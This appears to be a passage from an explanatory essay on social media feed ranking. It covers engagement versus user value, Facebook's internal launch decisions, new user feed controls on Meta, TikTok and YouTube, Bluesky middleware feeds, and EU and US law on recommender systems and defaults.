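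People who get unwanted alerts become irritated and learn to ignore later ones, so a platform might benefit from sending fewer. A feed full of arguments may not irritate its readers at all, so showing fewer arguments may not bring the same benefit.

### Do user value and profit converge?

Many people in the industry believe that what is good for users is eventually good for business. When Zuckerberg announced Facebook's 2018 change, he said he expected people to spend less time there, but that the time would be more valuable and the business would benefit in the long run. The reasoning is that people leave once they notice that a feed wastes their time. The results on clickbait, tabloid videos and notifications are consistent with this reasoning.

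But the threat of leaving protects users less than this suggests. A platform can keep a user by being only slightly better for her than quitting. In the numerical example based on Kleinberg and colleagues' model, use peaked at the point where the user gained nothing from the app. A patient, well-informed company that maximised use would therefore stop just short of driving her away, leaving her with almost no benefit.

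The opposing view is that the first platform to change would lose attention to its competitors. The toxicity experiment offers some support. People whose feeds the extension cleaned spent 1.8 more minutes a day, an increase of 22%, on 38 related sites it did not clean, with most of the extra time going to other social media such as Reddit. The estimated losses for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube add up to about 2.3 minutes a day, so most of the missing time may have gone to rivals. If so, a company might refuse to be the first to make its feed calmer, even if it agreed that every feed should be.

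In the advertising experiment, however, neither removing ads nor making them less relevant led many people to move to competing platforms. People whose friends are all on one network also can't easily leave it for long.

The two views predict different results, so it should be possible to test them:

| Test | If value and profit converge | If competition punishes the first mover |
|---|---|---|
| One platform changes its ranking for a year or more and its rivals don't | Use falls at first, then rises above its old level | Use stays down, and time on rival platforms stays up |
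| All the large platforms in a country change together | Each gains about as much as it would have alone | Most of the loss disappears |

The first test would be convincing only if it covered whole regions, so that creators and friends could react, and tracked revenue and people's use of other apps. No company can run the second test alone. A law that applied to every platform in some countries would come closest to it.

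The evidence supports only a guess, but I think ranking by values is probably also good for profit when it demotes things that annoy the person who sees them, such as clickbait. It probably isn't when it demotes political contempt, which many readers enjoy at other people's expense. Ruth, whose shouting match ended up in strangers' feeds, never had an account, so she can't punish the platform by leaving.

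### Who decides on a launch

Inside a large company, different teams advocate for different goals. Facebook had a civic integrity team to protect public debate, and Instagram had one for well-being. These teams could design and test a new ranking, but senior executives could refuse to launch it.

In 2020, Facebook dropped its demotion of posts that users had called "bad for the world". The demotion had produced good results except that people opened Facebook less often, according to an internal message obtained by The New York Times. A document that the former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 records that Zuckerberg wouldn't launch another change widely if it meant a material loss of "MSI", or meaningful social interactions, the goal he had announced in 2018. Facebook had turned a statement of values into a metric, and changes that served other values then had to avoid lowering it.

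This can happen even if none of the executives care most about engagement. A big platform can measure a half-percent drop in use within two weeks. A change in well-being is usually too small to detect, and Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes don't even affect satisfaction with the platform enough to measure reliably. So the executives have to weigh a definite loss in use against a benefit that may not exist.

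Platforms sometimes put other concerns ahead of engagement. In 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher for predicted comments and shares. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in 2023 that Threads wouldn't promote politics or hard news because the extra engagement and revenue weren't worth the scrutiny and negativity. Outside pressure can matter a lot. One internal discussion of hiding like counts on Instagram focused on how well the press and parents would receive the change. Cunningham and colleagues also list advertisers, regulators, app stores and ethics among platforms' reasons for caring about quality.

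Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from one company and from documents leaked by frustrated employees, which probably over-represent rejected proposals. Still, the mismatch between what companies can measure quickly and what they say they want would exist at any company. A company could address this by deciding before a test how much usage it will give up for a given improvement, and by letting promising changes run for at least three months. Executives would then set the weight on engagement openly, rather than letting it override every other goal at each launch meeting.

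## Feed controls on today's platforms and in law

No large platform appears to let its users change how much engagement counts in the ranking, but since late 2025 several have let people tell the recommender what they want, usually by naming topics. European law now lets people ask the biggest platforms for a feed that isn't based on a profile of them, and some American states restrict the feeds that platforms may give to minors.

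In a June 2026 essay, reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, Adam Mosseri described the problem these controls are meant to solve. People used to shape their feeds by choosing whom to follow. TikTok never relied on this, and other platforms moved away from it: YouTube in 2016, X and Threads in 2023, and Instagram gradually from 2020. Mosseri thinks that as software gets better at predicting what people want, "our sense of agency gets smaller".

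### What users can set

Instagram's control, "Your Algorithm", opens with an AI-written summary of the topics a user seems to like. The user can then type in topics to see more or less of. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, updated twice) says the control reached Reels, the app's short videos, in December 2025, the Explore tab in April 2026 and the main feed in June. Posts that appear because of a chosen topic carry a label such as "From Running". In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter who tried the control added snowboarding and was surprised by how quickly the recommendations adjusted, though Instagram had labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding. The control had no option for fewer ads.

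Threads, Meta's rival to X, has two feed controls. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) announced the February launch of "Dear Algo" in four countries. A user writes a public post such as "Dear algo, show me more posts about podcasts", and her feed changes for three days. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. Public requests can be sociable for topics such as basketball, but they required someone who wanted fewer posts about miscarriage to disclose that publicly. In June Threads added "Your Algo", which takes private requests that last one, three or seven days, according to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*.

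Facebook followed in October 2026 with a list of topics and a way to give written instructions. When someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may ask them to explain in their own words. A language model combines the answer with Facebook's existing data on their behaviour. Meta claims that the recommendations change within the same session.

TikTok has had sliders for broad categories, such as sport, travel and current affairs, since 2024. In 2025 it added a filter that also catches words related to the ones a user blocks, so blocking "remodeling" reduces posts about renovation too. (This comes from ChatAI's *Social Platforms Turn to AI-Powered Feed Customization* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of TechCrunch's reporting.) Leech reports in *How to train your algorithm* that YouTube has been testing written requests with English-speaking desktop users in the United States.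 She also recalls that Elon Musk promised that by December 2025 people would be able to adjust their X feeds just by asking Grok.

X's older controls, such as muting an author or choosing "not interested", have the best-documented effects. X's weights apply to predicted reactions, so choosing "not interested" on one post affects other posts only if the model learns to predict the same reaction to them.

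### Topics, time limits and proof

A list of topics wouldn't help Daniel much, because he objects to shouting on any subject. He could describe what he means in a written instruction, and Facebook's box would presumably accept "fewer people sneering at each other". But the companies' own examples are nearly all topics, such as podcasts, a basketball game or a television show the user hasn't finished. The Threads example closest to a value is a request for less stressful news. None of these controls lets a user set how much caring should count relative to achievement, or how much either should count relative to engagement.

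Meta designed the time limits on Threads for passing interests. They suit values less well, because someone who wants less contempt in her feed this week will probably want the same next month. Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, said that if people engage a lot with the posts they asked for, their engagement should lead the main ranking to keep showing them (Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*). So a stated preference lasts if behaviour confirms it, which might be a sensible trial period for the nurse who thinks she ought to read about foreign policy. But a request for less of something can't easily become permanent this way, because people can't engage with posts they don't see.

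Checking whether a control works is harder still. Instagram labels posts it added because of a request, and Threads has promised similar labels, but neither shows which posts the request removed or what the feed would have looked like without it. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that Meta didn't disclose how much weight a request gets. *Tired of AI slop?* (Kumari, 2026) points out that Facebook users can influence recommendations, but the ranking system still decides what appears.

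| Control | Values or topics? | Does it last? | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram's "Your Algorithm" | Topics | No time limit stated | Labels on some recommended posts |
| Threads' "Dear Algo" and "Your Algo" | Mostly topics, in the user's words | One to seven days | Labels on requested posts, but not their weight |
| Facebook's topic list and written feedback | Topics, and possibly values in the user's words | Not stated | No published test |
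| TikTok's sliders and keyword filter | Topics and words | No time limit stated | No published test |
| YouTube's written requests | Kinds of video, in the user's words | Still a test | Researchers have tested only its older buttons |
| X's "not interested" and mute | Posts and authors | Depends on what the model learns | Published weights, but not whether X's servers use them |

Meta also offers blunter settings. Its *User Control* lists a switch for political recommendations, a word filter, a chronological feed, and an option to snooze suggested posts for 30 days. Users can check the word filter more easily than a request to see "less" of something, because they only need to see whether a post containing a blocked word appears.

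### Testing YouTube's buttons

Researchers can test a control without the platform's help if enough people volunteer. For *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, analysed data from 22,722 people who had installed its browser extension, which added a button to YouTube videos for rejecting recommendations. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in a comparison group, none. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones.

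| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Removing the video from the watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

YouTube replied that it deliberately doesn't let its controls block whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. Part of the dispute is therefore about what pressing "not interested" means. A viewer who rejects one video of a street fight may want to stop seeing all street fights, while YouTube may think she is rejecting only that video.

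A later audit found the same button more effective. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2024), Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic and then try to remove it from their recommendations. Repeatedly choosing "not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the home page on average, but had little effect on the recommendations beside a video. The accounts were far more persistent than a person who presses a button now and then and keeps watching, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. YouTube may also have changed its system. Both studies predate the written controls, so neither shows how well those work.

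Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube. Of these, 44% didn't know the button existed. Among those who did know, 82.8% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations, which is about 46% of everyone surveyed.

*Social Media Today* wrote of Instagram's new control, "People won't use it, of course", but gave no data, and Meta doesn't appear to have published any. The YouTube survey suggests this prediction is too pessimistic about buttons beside a post, but it may be right about a list of topics behind an icon, which people have to remember and maintain. In the test of Compass, people who had only a settings page hardly ever used it to refine their preferences.

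### Choosing a ranking made by someone else

All these controls leave the platform in charge of the ranking. In 2020 Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford University proposed that independent organisations write "middleware", software that sits between a platform and its users and filters or ranks what they see. A user could choose a ranking from her newspaper, her church or a university and still reach all her friends. The group was mainly worried that a few companies had so much power over public debate, and didn't want governments to take it over.

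Bluesky, a social network similar to X, comes closest to a working example. It has promoted custom feeds as "algorithmic choice" since 2023. *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026) explains that anyone can run a feed on their own server. When a user opens the feed, Bluesky sends their identifier to that server, which returns a ranked list of posts for Bluesky to display. Bluesky puts no constraints on the list, and users can pin several feeds and swipe between them. One popular feed favours people who rarely post, which partly offsets the advantage that chronological order gives to people who post all day.

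Greenwood and Garg's own feed, Paper Skygest, shows posts about academic papers by people the user follows, newest first. Between its launch in March 2025 and mid-September, it averaged 1,029 users a day, without advertising. One user was grateful for it because her usual feed had "descended into full politics". About half of the people in the analysis hardly came back after the first week, but the rest were using the feed nearly as often 16 weeks after their first visit. It averaged 1,614 users a week, perhaps one in 190 of the people it might suit, based on the more than 300,000 academics other researchers have identified on the network.

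Another Bluesky feed, MySky, lets users set the trade-off between engagement and constructiveness, which the big platforms control themselves. It scores each post for predicted engagement and for how constructive it is, meaning qualities such as reasoned argument, curiosity and respect. The two scores have equal weight by default, and users can change either weight. They can also choose where candidate posts come from and see why each post was ranked where it was. This is close to the formula that adds an engagement term to value scores, but it runs on a real network and uses one value instead of 19.

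Jonathan Stray, who helped run the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, describes the feed in AT Protocol's *MySky* and says it reaches over 60,000 people a day. That would be up to about 6% of Bluesky's daily users, based on the little over a million it had in October 2025, if the network hasn't grown much since. The audience figure comes from the project itself and doesn't show how many people have adjusted the weights. Stray also cites the Challenge as evidence that bridging feeds reduce polarization, though the ranker that only promoted constructive posts had no significant effect by itself.

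### Objections to middleware

Daphne Keller, a Stanford legal scholar who is sympathetic to middleware, described several practical problems with it in 2021, including privacy. To rank someone's Facebook feed, an outside company would need to read posts that friends wrote for that person, and those friends never agreed to this. The problem is smaller on Bluesky because posts and likes are already public, but a feed's operator still learns when each user opens it. Greenwood and Garg used such records to show that people were four times as likely to like the first post in the feed as the fifth. They told users about the research and let them opt out, but they added this notice several months after launch, and another operator might never add one.

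Defenders can reply that a middleware company doesn't have to receive private posts. It could send its scoring software to the platform, which would run it and return only the order of the posts. That would protect the friends' privacy, but the company would have to trust the platform to run the software honestly.

Middleware also costs money. Stray says that collecting and analysing every post on the network takes thousands of dollars a month, which most hobbyists couldn't afford. His project's solution is to do this once and let other developers build on it. Even $9,000 a month would be only 15 cents per user if there were 60,000 users. But that excludes salaries, and a network the size of Facebook has far more to process. Somebody would also have to persuade Facebook to share its advertising revenue with the companies that replace its ranking, or persuade users to pay.

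Perhaps few people will bother to switch feeds. The Princeton researchers who built Bonsai, a tool for making Bluesky feeds, acknowledge that not everyone is ready to put in the effort (Princeton University's *What happens when social media users take back control?*). In March 2026, Bluesky announced Attie, an AI assistant meant to make this easier by building feeds from written prompts. By the end of the month, 142,695 users had blocked Attie's account and 2,259 had followed it, according to MediaCat UK's *Bluesky trials agentic social app*. They were probably reacting to AI more than to choosing feeds. Even if only a minority switches, the possibility may put some pressure on the platform to improve its own feed, though not much if the people who leave it are few and unusual.

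The most worrying objection to middleware is that people might isolate themselves by choosing rankings that flatter their own side and insult the other. The feeds Milli and colleagues built from stated preferences give some support to this. Supporters of middleware answer that one company deciding what everyone sees is worse than people choosing badly for themselves. That is a fair answer about power, but it doesn't address contempt, which harms people who had no part in the choice. A platform that wanted every feed to demote contempt would have to impose that rule on outside rankings too, which would give it back some of the power middleware was supposed to remove.

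### European law and the right to switch off profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act has two articles on recommender systems. Article 27 requires platforms, except those run by small companies, to explain in plain language which criteria matter most in their rankings and why. A platform that offers several rankings must let users switch between them at any time, with a control that is easy to reach from the feed. Article 38 requires services with at least 45 million users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things about someone.

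Together these give people a right to a less personal feed, but not to one that serves them better. A platform can satisfy Article 38 by showing the newest posts from followed accounts, and presumably also by showing whatever is most popular in the country. It doesn't have to offer a feed ranked by caring or accuracy. If Daniel lived in Utrecht, the law would let him switch from the engagement feed to one that showed him the newest angry posts first.

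Facebook and Instagram already had a feed without profiling, but people had trouble finding it, and the apps went back to the profiled feed whenever a user reopened them or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta. On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta had broken Article 27 by not making the setting accessible enough, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The court also found that the automatic reset was a prohibited "dark pattern", an interface designed to undermine people's choices, under Article 25 (Kienhuis Legal's *National application of the DSA in dispute against Meta*).

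The court ordered Meta to make the option without profiling directly and easily accessible for the home page, reels and comments, and to preserve a user's choice (DLA Piper, 2025). It gave Meta two weeks to comply, partly because a Dutch election was due on 29 October. Each day of delay would cost Meta €100,000, up to €5 million (AFP, via SpaceDaily).

Meta said it couldn't meet the deadline and won a postponement until 31 December, so the election took place under the old design. It changed the apps for Dutch users in January 2026, according to DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design* (2026). On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the orders. It found that Meta had carried out most but not all of the measures, and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million because the old maximum hadn't been enough of an incentive (Security.NL's *Meta verliest hoger beroep in zaak over profilerende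 tijdlijn Facebook en Instagram* (2026)). At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days.

Both rulings came in a fast-track case, which yields only provisional orders. Meta maintains that it complies with the Act and has announced full proceedings. The orders protect only users in the Netherlands. A user in Antwerp, Belgium, has the same rights under the Act, but no court order obliges Meta to fix her app.

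Enforcing even this modest right took a lot of work. To check whether Meta was obeying, staff at Bits of Freedom spent months using its apps more than they ever had (Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026)). They could check by hand, because anyone can close an app, reopen it and see which feed appears. If a court ordered Meta to respect users' values, checking compliance would require a much more elaborate test.

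### American law and the platform's right to speak

The United States has no federal law like Article 38, and the Constitution may limit how much legislators can regulate feeds. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Kagan's majority opinion held that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts by its own standards, much as a newspaper does, which gives legal support to the platform's claim to an editorial style.

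The Court said its opinion didn't address feeds that respond only to how users behave, without applying the platform's own standards. A pure engagement feed might therefore get less protection than one that promotes civility, because a preference for civility is plainly a point of view. If so, a law that forced platforms to promote constructive posts would be harder to defend than one that restricted engagement ranking. It is unclear whose expression a feed would be if each user set the weights.

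The state laws aimed most directly at ranking protect minors. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, prohibits platforms from giving a minor an "addictive feed" without a parent's consent. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block this part of the law as a whole, reasoning that whether a personalised feed is expressive depends on how it works. Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own cases, and the law's effect on each company depends partly on the outcome. The ban covers users a platform knows to be minors, and from January 2027 platforms will have to make a reasonable effort to establish which users are adults.

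With some exceptions, the law defines a feed as "addictive" if it selects or ranks posts using information that the user provided or that is associated with her. The definition doesn't mention addiction or engagement. Read literally, it seems to include a feed that a 15-year-old has ordered with her own sliders for caring and tradition, even if the ranking gives engagement no weight. Legislators who want to protect teenagers from engagement ranking might do better to name it in the law and exempt rankings that use only what a person has deliberately asked for.

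New York passed a similar law, the SAFE for Kids Act, in 2024. It takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules, which she proposed in September 2025.

| Rule | Does it grant a choice or fix a default? |
|---|---|
| Article 27 (EU) | Neither by itself. It makes existing choices visible and easy to reach |
| Article 38 (EU) | Grants a choice of a feed without profiling. The profiled feed can remain the default |
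| Amsterdam orders | Make the user's choice last. New users can still start with profiling |
| California's SB 976 | Fixes a default for minors, which only a parent can change |
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | The same, once it takes effect |
| *Moody v. NetChoice* | Neither. It limits what legislators can require of a platform's own ranking |

### Who sets the default

The difference between a choice and a default matters because people tend to keep the default. In a 2001 study of an American company's retirement plan, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that 86% of new employees took part when the company enrolled them automatically, compared with 49% of those who had been hired shortly before and had to sign up. Anyone in either group could have switched by filling in a form.

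Defaults may work somewhat differently for feeds, because people see their feed every day and rarely think about their pension. But Mosseri has said that when Instagram makes the chronological feed the default, "people use the app a lot less". If everyone who preferred the ranked feed had switched back, use should hardly have fallen. Many people apparently kept the chronological feed and used it less.

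A platform can change people's feeds considerably without offering a setting, as Threads did in October 2026. Users suddenly began seeing more posts from accounts they followed, and many were delighted. Some thought that fake accounts had vanished because of a recent cyberattack on Yandex, a Russian technology company, but Meta said it had changed the ranking, according to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 (2026). The new default reached people who would never have opened a settings page. The risk is that Meta could just as well have shown users fewer posts from accounts they followed and left them equally unsure why.

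*Better Feeds*, a set of proposals that the Knight-Georgetown Institute published in 2025, puts much of its emphasis on defaults. The institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, wants feeds to serve "long-term user value", meaning what people would want on reflection. It doesn't regard chronological order as the answer. It recommends that platforms:

- publish the data and weights their rankings use, and the measures by which they judge their product teams
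- offer an easy choice of rankings, including at least one designed for long-term value
- give minors that ranking by default
- keep some users out of ranking changes for a year or more, compare them with everyone else, and publish the results after an independent audit

The last recommendation would address the problem that short tests make junk look profitable, and would give outsiders evidence they now get only when employees leak it. The main difficulty is measuring long-term value, because both retention and survey answers can mislead. An auditor would therefore need to examine the choice of measure as well as the results.

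An American legislature that imposed such a default on adults would also have to overcome the precedent in *Moody*. It may be easier to require platforms to publish weights and test results, though platforms have challenged disclosure laws as compelled speech too. Companies could adopt the proposals voluntarily, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute found in later conversations with platform designers and product managers that many companies still tie employees' performance targets closely to engagement. These targets often give the people who would have to design a better default a personal reason to keep the current one.
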